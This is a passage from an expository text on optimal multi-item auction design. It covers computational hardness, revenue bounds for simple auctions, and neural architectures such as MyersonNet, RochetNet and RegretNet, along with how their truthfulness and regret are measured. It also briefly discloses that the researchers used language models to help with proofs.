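Liu and colleagues also prove that identical distributions do not make the general problem easy. If the number of possible values can grow, finding the best auction is #P-hard even with one buyer, and also with just two items and many bidders. In their hard examples with one buyer, the best auction sells a single bundle at one of two known prices, and the difficulty is deciding which price earns more.

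For two items and many bidders, the choice between DSIC and BIC also affects how hard the best auction is to compute. An efficient algorithm can find the highest BIC revenue, because each bidder's incentives depend only on averages over the rivals' reports. A DSIC auction has to satisfy the incentive constraints for every list of reports, and the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of bidders.

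### What language models contributed to the proofs

Liu and colleagues say they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for their paper. They conceived the two-level theorem and the one-buyer hardness theorem and worked out the key steps of both proofs. GPT-6 Pro then wrote the detailed proofs under their direction. They developed the two-item hardness theorem from their ideas in long discussions with GPT-6 Pro, which did much of the technical work. They used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to draft the text, run numerical experiments and check the proofs. No result relies on the experiments, and the researchers say they verified everything themselves.

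An AI system worked more independently on a related question, how much revenue simple auctions lose. Giannakopoulos and Hahn recount that Cogentic, a system of AI agents used by a group at Google, proved on its own that the optimal revenue from one additive buyer with independent values is at most 3.52 times the revenue from the better of two simple options, selling the items separately or selling them all as one bundle. The best earlier bound was 5.2. Giannakopoulos and Hahn already had a bound of 3.5 when the Google result appeared. They credit its proof technique with influencing many of their later arguments, which lowered the bound to 2.5.

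### How much a seller loses without lotteries

Neither selling items separately nor selling them all in a single bundle uses lotteries, so the bound of 2.5 also limits the revenue lost by avoiding lotteries. With one additive buyer and independent values, the best menu without lotteries earns at least 40 percent of the optimal revenue. If the values of all the items have the same distribution, Giannakopoulos and Hahn lower the bound to 2.15, which raises the guarantee to about 47 percent.

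A seller who avoids lotteries may actually lose much less. Giannakopoulos and Hahn also construct an example in which the optimal auction earns at least 2.19 times as much as the better of the two simple auctions. But the auction that earns this much has no lotteries either, so the example shows what the seller loses by using a simple auction, not what she loses by avoiding lotteries. In the previous section's example, with one item worth 1 or 2 and the other worth 1 or 3, a seller who avoids lotteries loses about 5 percent. In the two-level setting of Liu and colleagues, she loses nothing.

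A seller who commits in advance to one of the simple auctions has weaker guarantees. For m items, the optimal revenue is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the revenue from selling them separately, or about 2.93 times for ten items. A single bundle can earn as little as about 1/m of the optimum when the items have different distributions, but always earns at least 40 percent when they have the same distribution. For two items with the same distribution sold separately, the earlier factor of about 1.28 is the exact worst case and equals 1 + w, where w·e^w = 1/e.

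### Which cases have an exact solution now

| Bidders | Items | Values | Optimal auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, additive | Up to six, identical | Uniform on [0,1] | A price for each number of items |
| One, additive | Any number, may differ | Finitely many, all high enough | One bundle that everyone buys |
| One, unit-demand | Any number, may differ | Distribution x^(α_j) on [0,1] | The same price for every item |
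| One, unit-demand | Any number, identical | Uniform on [c, c + 1], c up to a threshold | The same price for every item |
| Any number, identical | Any number, identical | Two levels | DSIC: Liu and colleagues; BIC: Mertzanidis and Terzoglou |
| Any number, may differ | Two, identical | Two levels | BIC: Mertzanidis and Terzoglou |
| Any number, identical | Two, may differ | Two levels | BIC, in seven cases: Mertzanidis and Terzoglou |

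"Identical" in the table means that the values have the same distribution. All the values are independent. Pavlov's two-item solutions and the example with values on [4,16] and [4,7] are further cases for one buyer.

Every formula in the table for several bidders, including the newest, assumes two levels. A 2026 result extended Yao's DSIC solution from two items to any number. None of these formulas covers the case where the bidders differ from one another and the items do too, and none gives the best DSIC auction for unlike bidders. A single formula for any number of unlike items is unlikely, because that problem is #P-hard even with one buyer and two levels.

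When each item has three or more possible values, a seller can still compute an exact optimum in some cases without a formula. Liu and colleagues note that if all the values are independent draws from one finite distribution, an efficient algorithm exists whenever two of three numbers are fixed: the number of bidders, the number of items and the number of possible values. The hardness theorems apply when the number of possible values grows along with one of the other two numbers, so they don't rule out an explicit solution for three possible values.

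## Networks with the characterization built in

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters, and training changes them in small steps to raise some measured quantity. If a network could output any allocation and any payments, the seller would have to train it for revenue and truthfulness at once, and it would usually end up only nearly truthful. Myerson's and Rochet's theorems describe exactly which functions are truthful, so a designer can build a network that can represent only those functions. Training then only has to raise revenue, and if it goes badly, the auction earns too little but is still truthful.

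Dütting, Feng and colleagues built two networks of this kind in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2019). MyersonNet is for selling one item to several bidders, and RochetNet is for selling several items to one buyer.

### MyersonNet

MyersonNet gives each bidder i an increasing function h_i that turns a bid into a score. The item goes to the bidder with the highest score, or stays with the seller if every score is negative. The winner pays the bid at which their score would have equaled the larger of zero and the highest rival score. If each h_i is bidder i's virtual value function, this is Myerson's auction for regular distributions. Training finds suitable functions from samples of bidders' values without estimating a density.

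Each h_i is a *min-max network*, a design introduced by Sill in the 1990s. It consists of several groups of straight lines, all with positive slopes:

h_i(b) = min_k max_j (w_kj·b + c_kj), with w_kj = e^(a_kj).

Here k indexes the groups and j indexes the lines within a group. Training adjusts a_kj and c_kj, and the exponential keeps every slope positive. A maximum of lines can only bend upward and a minimum only downward, but together they can approximate any continuous increasing function, given enough lines.

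The seller also needs the inverse of h_i to compute the price, and she can read it off the same parameters:

h_i⁻¹(y) = max_k min_j (y − c_kj)/w_kj.

As the bid rises, a group's maximum reaches y when the first of its lines does, which explains the inner minimum. The minimum over groups reaches y only when the last group does, which explains the outer maximum.

The auction is truthful for any parameters. Let T be the larger of zero and the highest rival score. Bidder i wins when h_i(b_i) exceeds T. Because h_i is strictly increasing, this happens exactly when b_i exceeds h_i⁻¹(T), which is also the price the winner pays. The bidder's own report affects neither T nor h_i, so the bidder faces a fixed price and does best by reporting its true value. Individual rationality holds ex post, as in a second-price auction.

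### One pair of bids through the network

For bidders with values uniform on [0,1] and [0,2], the virtual values are straight lines, so one line per bidder is enough. A slope of w = 2 for both bidders, with intercepts c = −1 for bidder 1 and c = −2 for bidder 2, gives h_1(b) = 2b − 1 and h_2(b) = 2b − 2. If they bid 0.7 and 1.3, their virtual values are 0.4 and 0.6.

| Step | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
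|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Score to beat | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Price if they win | (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 | (0.4 + 2)/2 = 1.2 |
| Chance of winning during training, κ = 10 | 0.119 | 0.879 |
| Final auction | loses | wins and pays 1.2 |

During training, the network replaces the exact choice of winner with a *softmax*, which gives every bidder some chance:

g_i = e^(κ·y_i)/(1 + Σ_j e^(κ·y_j)),

where y_i is bidder i's score and the 1 stands for the seller, whose score is zero. The quantity that training raises is the average, over sampled bids, of each bidder's chance of winning times their price if they win. For this pair of bids it is 0.119 × 0.8 + 0.879 × 1.2, or about 1.15. A larger κ brings the softmax closer to the exact rule. Dütting and colleagues used κ = 1,000, which makes bidder 2 practically certain to win here.

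The softmax is necessary because training relies on gradients. Under the exact rule, a slightly higher reserve either raises the price a little or loses the sale entirely. The gradient at a sampled bid reflects the higher price but not the possible lost sale, so training would keep pushing reserves up. With a softmax, the chance of a sale declines gradually as the reserve rises, so the gradient reflects that loss too.

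Bidders would not accept the softened auction, because bidder 1 has a 12 percent chance of paying 0.8 for an item they value at 0.7. But nobody bids during training, and afterwards the seller uses the learned functions in the exact auction.

The scores need not be virtual values. If the seller doubles both functions in the example, the same bidder wins at the same price. More generally, applying the same strictly increasing function to every score changes neither the winner nor the price, as long as the function maps zero to zero. *Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions* (2022) makes this point about MyersonNet and uses the network as a seller that keeps updating its functions from actual bids. In one of its simulations, the seller learned the optimal functions within 200 iterations. However, the truthfulness proof covers only a single auction with fixed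 functions. A bidder whose bids affect later prices may gain by bidding below their true value.

### How close MyersonNet came

Dütting and colleagues tested MyersonNet on four problems whose optimal auctions were already known. They used five groups of ten lines for each bidder, trained the network on 1,000 sampled lists of values, and tested it on another 1,000.

| Bidders' values | Optimal revenue | MyersonNet | Second-price, no reserve |
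|---|---|---|---|
| Three bidders, uniform on [0,1] | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.500 |
| Five bidders, bidder i uniform on [0,i] | 2.314 | 2.305 | 2.025 |
| Three bidders, exponential with mean 3 | 2.749 | 2.747 | 2.500 |
| Three bidders, irregular mixture | 2.368 | 2.355 | 2.210 |

The network lost the most, about half a percent, on the irregular mixture from the earlier ironing example. In that mixture, all values between 2.38 and 4.38 have the same ironed virtual value, 0.764. A strictly increasing function cannot reproduce this flat stretch, since it always gives a bid of 4 a higher score than a bid of 3.

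If all three bidders had the same strictly increasing function, the bidder with the highest value would always win. The auction would then be a second-price auction with a reserve, which earns at most about 2.344. The exact optimum is about 2.375 (slightly above the sampled figure in the table), so ironing adds about 0.03 to revenue.

MyersonNet can get some of this because each bidder has a separate function. It can imitate the rule that favors the tied bidder whose name comes first in the alphabet by making the favored bidder's function almost flat just above 0.764 and the other's almost flat just below. But when the favored bidder's value is just under 2.38, they should lose to a rival value of 2.38, and when it is just over 2.38, they should beat a rival value of 4.38. The favored bidder's score would have to jump at 2.38, which a min-max function can't do because it is continuous. It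 can approximate the jump with a steep line, and a steep enough line makes the error small, but some error always remains.

The design also relies on bidders' values being independent. When values are correlated, the right score also depends on rivals' bids, and a bidder who raises their bid could raise a rival's score by more than their own. For this reason, *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* warns against confusing a monotone min-max network with a monotone allocation.

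### RochetNet is a menu

For one buyer and several items, Rochet's theorem identifies truthful mechanisms with convex utility functions whose slopes are the winning probabilities. RochetNet represents such a function as the highest of J flat planes and zero:

u(v) = max{0, α_1·v − p_1, …, α_J·v − p_J}.

Each α_j contains a number between 0 and 1 for each item, and p_j is a single number. A maximum of planes is convex, and the limits on α_j keep the slopes between 0 and 1.

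Each plane is also an option on a menu, offering the items with the probabilities in α_j at price p_j. The buyer gets the option with the highest utility for the reported values. This proves truthfulness directly, because a false report can only lead to another option on the same menu. Manelli and Vincent's optimal menu for two uniform items is a RochetNet with three planes. For a unit-demand buyer, Dütting and colleagues require the probabilities in each α_j to sum to at most 1.

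Training again uses a softmax. With s_j(v) for the softened probability that a buyer with values v chooses option j, the quantity to minimize is

L = −E[Σ_j p_j·s_j(v)], where s_j(v) = e^(κ(α_j·v − p_j))/Σ_l e^(κ(α_l·v − p_l)).

Both sums include the option of buying nothing, for which α and p are zero. Otherwise training could raise every price forever.

For a single buyer, the slope of the softened revenue with respect to p_j is

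s_j·[1 − κ·(p_j − p̄)],

where p̄ is the average price that buyer pays under the softmax. A buyer who clearly prefers option j has s_j = 1 and p̄ = p_j, so the slope is 1: the buyer simply pays the increase. Now take a buyer who is evenly split between buying nothing and buying a bundle for 0.862. With κ = 1,000, the slope is 0.5 × (1 − 431) = −215, so this one buyer outweighs 215 others who would pay the higher price. Training therefore balances higher payments against lost sales, as Chen and Gui's calculation with small price changes did. It needs large samples, because buyers this close to indifference are rare. Dütting and colleagues drew 32,768 new lists of values for each of 20,000 steps.

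Hertrich, Tao and Végh (2023) show in *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* that the gap between the softened revenue and the menu's true revenue shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/κ, provided the density of the buyer's values has an upper limit.

### Tests against known solutions

With 1,000 planes, RochetNet recovered the known optimum in every one-buyer case that Dütting and colleagues reported. All of these cases have two items.

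| Buyer and values | Optimal revenue | RochetNet |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, both uniform on [0,1] | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Additive, uniform on [4,16] and [4,7] | 9.781 | 9.779 |
| Additive, uniform over the triangle where the values sum to at most 1 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| Unit-demand, both uniform on [0,1] | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Unit-demand, both uniform on [2,3] | 2.137 | 2.136 |

The figures come from test samples, so the optimum for the first row appears as 0.550 instead of 0.549. The network also found the lotteries that the second and fifth cases require. Training took about 10 minutes for the first and last cases, compared with 11 hours for another network in the same paper that had no theorem built in.

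Dütting and colleagues then used RochetNet to test Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias's conjecture that the Straight-Jacket Auction remains optimal for more than six items. For seven to ten items, they used a network with 10,000 planes that could offer lotteries and set any prices. They required it to treat all items alike, which does not reduce the maximum revenue when the items have the same distribution.

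| Items | Revenue of the Straight-Jacket Auction | RochetNet's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.943239 | 0.000023 |
| 7 | 2.318032 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.699307 | 0.000002 |
| 9 | 3.086125 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.477781 | 0.000059 |

The network never found a better auction, and its allocations and payments essentially matched the conjectured ones. Dütting and colleagues call this strong evidence for the conjecture. It is not proof, because training may miss a better menu. At ten items the network fell short of the conjectured auction by about 0.002 percent, so it could also have missed an auction that was better by that amount.

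RochetNet also led to a new theorem. Suppose an additive buyer's values are uniform over the triangle with corners (0,1), (c,1) and (0,2), so the two values are correlated. Nobody had solved this case. Dütting and colleagues trained the network for c = 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, guessed the general pattern from the four menus, and proved it with the duality method of Daskalakis and colleagues. For c up to 1, the seller offers only the bundle, at (2 + √(1 + 3c))/3. For larger c, she offers two options:

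- item 2 with a 1/c chance of item 1, for 4/3;
- both items for 1 + c/3.

With c = 3, for example, the lottery includes a one-third chance of item 1, the bundle costs 2, and the seller earns about 1.48 from the menu. Hashimoto and colleagues later used trained menus in the same way to arrive at a proof for unit-demand buyers.

### Why training doesn't get stuck

These results are surprising because revenue can have several peaks as prices change. With one item and the irregular mixture, a price of 2 earns 1, a price of 3 earns 0.75, and a price of 4 earns 0.80. A network with a single option that starts near 4 would stay there, since small moves away from 4 lower revenue.

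Additional options provide a way around the dip. Give the network three options. At the start, two of them sell the item for 4 and the third gives nothing for nothing. At the end, one of the first two has become the empty option, and the other two sell the item for 2. Halfway along the straight line between these menus, the buyer can choose between:

- half a chance of the item for 1;
- half a chance of the item for 2;
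- the item for certain for 3.

Buyers with values between 2 and 4, who make up 30 percent, choose the first option. The 20 percent with higher values choose the third. The menu earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.90, midway between 0.80 and 1, and revenue rises steadily along the whole path.

Hertrich and colleagues turned this idea into a general proof of *mode connectivity*. Two menus are ε-mode-connected if a continuous path joins them along which revenue never falls more than ε below the lower of the two menus' revenues. Suppose each menu has K + 1 options, counting "buy nothing", but buyers choose from at most √(K + 1) of them. Then a menu of the same size has room for every pair of chosen options, one from each menu. At any point on the path, a buyer picks the blend of their favorites from the two menus, because no other blend offers more utility, and pays the same blend of the two prices.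 Revenue is therefore at least the weighted average of the revenues at the ends.

Their first theorem requires only that buyers choose from this small set with probability at least 1 − ε, when values are scaled so that no buyer's total exceeds 1. The menus are then ε-mode-connected by a path of five straight pieces. In an experiment that fits this condition, Dütting and colleagues gave RochetNet 10,000 options for a problem whose optimal menu is infinite, and buyers in a large test sample chose only 59 of them, fewer than √10,000 = 100. The seller can delete the unused options, which also makes the trained menu easy to read.

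The second theorem drops the condition but needs menus of at least ⌈4/ε²⌉^(2m) options for m items. For two items and ε = 0.1, that is about 26 billion options, so the theorem is of little use for networks of a practical size. The evidence for the first theorem's condition is better but comes from few experiments, and Hertrich and colleagues leave a systematic test to later work. They also stress that mode connectivity doesn't prove that training succeeds, because even if a path to a better menu exists, the slope at the current menu may not point along it. If training settles on a poor menu, they advise the seller to enlarge it and train again.

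### From finite menus to pricing functions

A finite menu becomes unwieldy as the number of items grows. If ten items are each independently worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best policy is to charge 1 for each item, but a menu has to list all 1,023 nonempty sets of items to express it. With 30 items, the menu would need about a billion entries.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose TEDI in *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization*. TEDI learns a function f(x) that sets a price for every possible list of winning probabilities x. In the example, f(x) = x_1 + … + x_10 would be optimal. The buyer gets the x that maximizes v·x − f(x), so the mechanism is truthful for the same reason a menu is. The network makes f convex, which makes the buyer's best choice easy to compute without ruling out any truthful mechanism. Subtracting f(0) ensures that a buyer who gets nothing pays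 nothing.

TEDI cannot compute a softmax over a list during training, so it draws random allocations with probabilities proportional to e^(κ·utility). It estimates the slope of revenue from pairs of these draws, balancing higher payments against changed choices as RochetNet does. Ma and colleagues compared TEDI with a finite-menu network that used the same training settings where possible.

| One additive buyer, ten items | TEDI | Finite menu | Single bundle | Best known |
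|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item worth 0 or 1 | 4.913 | 4.057 | 3.306 | 5 |
| Each value uniform on [0,1] | 3.462 | 3.447 | 3.448 | 3.478 |

TEDI earned over 98 percent of the optimum in the first case, compared with 81 percent for the finite menu. When Ma and colleagues replaced f with an ordinary network that lacked convexity, revenue fell to zero in both cases.

The second row is less favorable to TEDI than it looks, because RochetNet had already earned more on the same problem. It earned 3.4777 with 10,000 options, identical treatment of the items and about 13 hours of training. A finite menu can therefore still earn more than TEDI when it is large enough and the seller knows a symmetry to impose. TEDI's advantage is clearest when the optimal policy has a simple formula but would need many menu options to write out.

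TEDI can serve several buyers only if the seller can make as many copies of each item as the buyers want, because nothing stops two buyers from choosing the same unit. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) extended RochetNet's menus to several bidders who compete for limited items.

### Learned ranking scores in advertising

Advertising platforms use a structure close to MyersonNet's, though not to maximize revenue alone. In a *generalized second-price auction* (GSP), the platform ranks advertisers by a score that depends on their bids, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept their position. *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising* (2020) replaces the usual hand-designed score with a neural network. Its inputs include the bid, predicted rates of clicks and purchases, the advertiser's budget, and the user's age, gender and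 income. The score has to rise with the bid so that the platform can invert it to find the price.

To invert an arbitrary network, the platform could search by repeated halving for the bid that produces a given output, but each trial requires another run of the network, and an advertising auction usually has about ten milliseconds to compute payments. A min-max function of the bid needs no search because its inverse is a formula.

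*Neural Auction* (2021) describes Deep Neural Auction, a successor to Deep GSP that Alibaba's shopping site Taobao put into its live advertising system. One part of the network summarizes the competing ads, and a monotone part turns each bid and its context into a score. The designers trained the whole system on the results of past auctions. In a live A/B test, it significantly outperformed Deep GSP and an older hand-designed auction on several performance measures.

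The test shows that a learned monotone score can work at the scale and speed of a large platform, but not that the auction maximizes revenue, since the platform was also pursuing other goals. A monotone score also doesn't guarantee truthful bidding. The truthfulness argument for MyersonNet applies when there is a single slot and an advertiser's bid doesn't affect its rivals' scores. With several slots, an advertiser can still gain by underbidding to take a lower slot at a lower price per click, as in the earlier example with 100 and 60 clicks.

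## Training a network to be nearly truthful

When several bidders compete for several items, Rochet's theorem still applies to each bidder separately, because each bidder chooses from a menu once the rivals' reports are fixed. But the bidders' favorite options may together require more of an item than the seller has. In 2019 nobody had a characterization of truthful auctions for this case that a network could use. Dütting and colleagues therefore built RegretNet, which can also represent untruthful auctions, and penalized it during training for whatever bidders could gain by lying.

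### The linear program it replaced

In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having a computer design the auction for each problem, an approach known as *automated mechanism design*. As with one buyer, the seller's problem is a linear program if each bidder's value can take only a few levels. The unknowns are the allocation probabilities and payments for every *profile*, a list of one possible value for each bidder.

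The program grows very quickly. With two bidders, three items and five levels, a profile contains six values, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles. Each needs six probabilities and two payments, which makes 125,000 unknowns. Each bidder could send 124 false reports or stay out, which adds 250 constraints per profile and about 3.9 million in total. Six levels require 20 million constraints, and seven require 81 million.

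Dütting and colleagues ran the five-level program for values uniform on [0,1]. It took 69 hours, and they could not solve a finer grid within a week. The auction's apparent revenue was 1.53, but rounding continuous values to five levels let bidders gain 0.019 on average by misreporting and made some pay more than their items were worth to them. RegretNet took about nine hours and earned 1.291, with an average gain from misreporting of less than 0.001.

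### RegretNet's two networks

RegretNet consists of an allocation network and a payment network. Both read the full table of bids, with a row for each bidder and a column for each item. The allocation network computes a score s_ij for giving item j to bidder i, and a score s_0j for keeping it. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

z_ij = e^(s_ij)/(e^(s_0j) + Σ_k e^(s_kj)).

For each item, the bidders' probabilities of winning it add up to less than 1, so the seller never promises more than she has. For unit-demand bidders, the network computes two sets of probabilities, one that limits each item to one bidder and one that limits each bidder to one item, and uses the smaller of the two probabilities for each bidder and item.

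The payment network computes a fraction f_i between 0 and 1 for each bidder and charges

p_i = f_i·Σ_j z_ij·b_ij,

where b_ij is bidder i's report for item j. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than the expected value of what they receive, whatever the rivals report. Individual rationality holds for any parameters, as it does in MyersonNet, but truthfulness does not.

To measure how far an auction is from being truthful, write u_i(v_i; b, v_−i) for the utility of a bidder with values v_i who reports b while the others report v_−i. The bidder's average regret is

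r_i = E[max_b u_i(v_i; b, v_−i) − u_i(v_i; v_i, v_−i)].

The difference is never negative, because the truth is one of the possible reports. An average of zero therefore means that lying is profitable at practically no profile, which is the DSIC condition. Regret does not measure violations of BIC. The half-price auction for two uniform bidders is BIC, yet each bidder's average regret is 1/8, because a bidder who knew the rival's report could usually do better.

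### One training step

Suppose a bidder values two items at 0.8 and 0.3. On truthful reports, the current network gives the bidder the items with probabilities 0.79 and 0.21 and charges 0.6 of the allocation's reported value. The allocation is worth 0.695, so the bidder pays 0.417 and keeps 0.278. Suppose also that reporting 0.6 for the first item lowers the probability of getting it to 0.74 and the fraction charged to 0.55. The bidder then pays 0.279 for an allocation worth 0.655 and keeps 0.376. The bidder can therefore gain at least 0.098 by misreporting at this profile.

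Each training step looks for such gains and then changes the network to reduce them:

1. The algorithm takes a batch of 128 profiles and, for every bidder in each, a candidate misreport.
2. With the network fixed, it moves each misreport 25 small steps in the direction that raises the bidder's utility.
3. It averages the gains over the batch to estimate each r_i.
4. With the misreports fixed, it moves the network's parameters one small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

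The loss combines revenue with a penalty for regret:

−(average revenue) + Σ_i [λ_i·r_i + (ρ/2)·r_i²].

After every 100 batches, the algorithm adds ρ·r_i to λ_i, so the penalty on a bidder's regret keeps growing until the regret disappears. This is the *augmented Lagrangian method*, a standard way to impose a constraint. The multiplier λ_i sets the weight of regret relative to revenue. When regret is small, a change that adds 0.004 to revenue and 0.001 to regret lowers the loss if λ_i is 3 but raises it if λ_i is 5. Training therefore favors revenue at first and truthfulness later.

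Dütting and colleagues made up to 80 passes through 640,000 profiles, or up to 400,000 training steps. They saved each profile's misreports between passes so the search could resume where it had stopped.

"Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning" also proves a generalization bound. With high probability, every auction the network can represent has average revenue and regret on new profiles close to those on the training profiles. The bound on the difference grows with the number of layers and parameters. It shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training profiles, so halving it takes about four times as many profiles.

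This bound assumes that the regret on the training profiles is the true maximum over all misreports. Dütting and colleagues proved a separate bound for a version that tries only a random sample of misreports. It has an extra error term because the sample may miss that maximum. Halving the term takes about four times as many misreports with two items, but about a thousand times as many with ten.

### The 2019 tests

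On the one-buyer problems with known solutions, RegretNet's revenue was within half a percent of the optimum or slightly above it, with average regret below 0.001. For two bidders and two items with all values uniform on [0,1], where no optimum was known, it earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction that Sandholm and Anton Likhodedov had found within certain families of affine maximizer auctions, which are exactly truthful. RegretNet also handled five bidders and ten items in under 13 hours.

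For one buyer and two uniform items, RegretNet earned 0.554, more than the optimum of 0.550. No truthful and individually rational auction can earn more than the optimum on average, so an auction that does must let some bidders profit by lying. The gap of 0.004 could also come from chance if the two figures used different test samples, since average revenue over 10,000 profiles has a standard error of about 0.004. But Dütting and colleagues attributed the gap to the remaining regret, and argued that such a small effect was very unlikely to explain the larger gap between 0.878 and 0.862.

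This argument is weaker than it looks, because a little regret can raise revenue by much more than the regret itself. Suppose one bidder has a value v uniform on [0,1] and wins a single item with probability (1 + v)/2. The payment identity gives a truthful payment of v²/4, which averages 0.083. Now add a surcharge of 0.03·v. By understating their value by d, the bidder saves 0.03·d but loses d²/4 because they win less often. The bidder gains most at d = 0.06, where the gain is 0.0009. If the bidder still tells the truth, the surcharge raises average revenue by 0.015, about 17 times the regret.

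A bidder loses almost nothing by telling a small lie when the chance of winning rises gradually with the reported value. Each type of bidder can pay slightly more than the type just below, and these small increases add up over the whole range. If bidders do lie, the extra revenue vanishes. When everyone understates their value by 0.06, or reports zero if the value is below 0.06, the seller earns 0.0825, slightly less than without the surcharge.

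Trained networks show the same pattern. In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) retrained RegretNet on the problem with one buyer and two uniform items. It earned 0.572, which is 0.022 above the optimum, with an average regret of 0.0007, and 0.551 with a regret of 0.00007. The figure of 0.878 therefore can't show on its own that a truthful auction for two bidders earns more than 0.862.

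### Symmetry between bidders and items

If all bidders have the same value distribution and the items are interchangeable, some optimal auction treats all bidders alike and all items alike. To get one, the seller can take any optimal auction and relabel the bidders and items at random before running it. Expected revenue stays the same, and truth-telling is still best because it was best under every labeling.

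RegretNet does not reliably find such symmetric auctions. Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design*, trained it for four bidders and five items and entered the same bids in every possible order. For most bid profiles, the gap between the highest and lowest revenue was 4 to 15 percent of the average. The network could also treat two bidders with identical bids differently. With six bidders and ten items, bidders could have reduced the seller's revenue by more than 8 percent by agreeing on the order in which to present themselves.

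EquivariantNet is a network that is symmetric by design. Each layer updates every cell of the bid table from the cell itself, its row, its column and the whole table, using the same weights for every cell, so reordering the bidders or items reorders the outcomes in the same way. With two items with uniformly distributed values, it earned 0.551 from one bidder, with an average regret of 0.00013, and 0.873 from two bidders, with an average regret of 0.001.

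Rahme and colleagues showed that symmetry reduces the data needed for training, though they did not claim higher revenue than RegretNet. Trained on only 20 profiles, EquivariantNet performed well on new ones, while RegretNet did not. Because the number of weights does not depend on the size of the table, they could also train EquivariantNet for one bidder with five items and use it for two to ten items. It did not transfer well to a different number of bidders.

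### A learned misreporter, attention and context

ALGnet, from *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020), replaces the search for misreports during training with a second network, the *misreporter*, which takes a profile and outputs a false report for every bidder. Training alternates between improving the misreporter against the current auction and improving the auction against the current misreporter. The auction's estimated regret is what the bidders gain from the misreporter's suggestions, so a poor misreporter makes the auction look more truthful than it is. The game is not zero-sum, because the auctioneer's objective also includes revenue.

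RegretFormer, which Ivanov and colleagues proposed, uses *attention*, the mechanism behind large language models. For each bid, an attention layer uses the bids themselves to compute how much weight to give every other bid in the same row or column, whereas EquivariantNet can use only row and column totals. RegretFormer is also symmetric by default, but the designer can add position markers to the input when bidders or items differ. RegretFormer needs more parameters than the older networks and takes longer to train.

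CITransNet, by Zhijian Duan and colleagues, also dates from 2022 and combines attention with RegretNet's training method. It takes in both the bids and context, meaning known information about the bidders and items, so the outcome can depend on both.

Ivanov and colleagues also changed the penalty. In RegretNet, the designer picks starting values and growth rates for λ and ρ without knowing how much regret they will produce, and poor choices can ruin the result. Each new problem needs its own tuning. Ivanov and colleagues let the designer set a *regret budget* instead, as a share of revenue. If the total estimated regret exceeds the budget, the penalty rises, and if it falls short, the penalty declines:

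γ ← max{0, γ + η·[log(regret/revenue) − log(budget)]}.

Here γ is the penalty on regret and η controls how quickly the penalty changes. The budget starts loose and tightens during training, because a network that must be truthful from the beginning can get stuck at low revenue. The same settings worked in all the experiments.

### Revenue under equal regret budgets

Ivanov and colleagues trained three of the architectures with the same budgets, for values uniform on [0,1]. The table gives revenue under the stricter budget, 0.01 percent of revenue. The last column gives the higher of the revenues from two exactly truthful auctions, one that applies Myerson's auction to each item separately and one that applies it to all the items as a bundle.

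| Bidders and items | RegretNet | EquivariantNet | RegretFormer | Simple truthful auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.825 | 0.750 | 0.861 | 0.839 |
| 2 bidders, 3 items | 1.249 | 1.226 | 1.327 | 1.278 |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 2.121 | 2.168 | 2.339 | 2.188 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 5.020 | 5.120 | 5.745 | 5.312 |

RegretNet and EquivariantNet earned less than a simple truthful auction in every row of the table. Both networks can closely approximate the simple auctions, so training must have failed to find them. Under a regret budget of 0.1 percent, all three networks beat the simple auctions, but part of that revenue may depend on bidders not exploiting the remaining regret, so the table may overstate how much a truthful auction could gain.

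RegretFormer seemed to be the exception. Ivanov and colleagues recognized that its revenue might be high only because its regret was harder to measure. To check, they tested RegretFormer with the most profitable misreports found against the other two networks. These did not reveal noticeably more regret than the misreports found against RegretFormer itself, so the researchers concluded that its advantage was real. However, all the misreports came from the same kind of search.

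### When the search misses the profitable lies

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements with a stronger search, which first finds the best misreport for each item separately and then improves on combinations of these. The table compares the average regret found by each network's original search with the average found by the stronger one.

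| Setting and network | Regret, original search | Regret, stronger search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items: RegretNet | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.878 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items: ALGnet | 0.00071 | 0.00072 | 0.880 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items: RegretFormer, 0.01% budget | 0.00004 | 0.01831 | 0.862 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items: RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items: ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
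| 3 bidders, 10 items: RegretFormer, 0.1% budget | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items: RegretNet | 0.00472 | 0.00525 | 6.76 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items: ALGnet | 0.00248 | 0.00519 | 6.74 |

RegretNet's published regrets were close to correct. ALGnet's were too low by a factor of two to three with ten items, and You and colleagues found a moderate underestimate for CITransNet. RegretFormer's regret with three bidders and ten items was over 70 times the published figure. With two bidders and two items, it was at least 2 percent of revenue, against a budget of 0.01 percent. RegretFormer's lead in the previous table is therefore not evidence that attention produces better truthful auctions.

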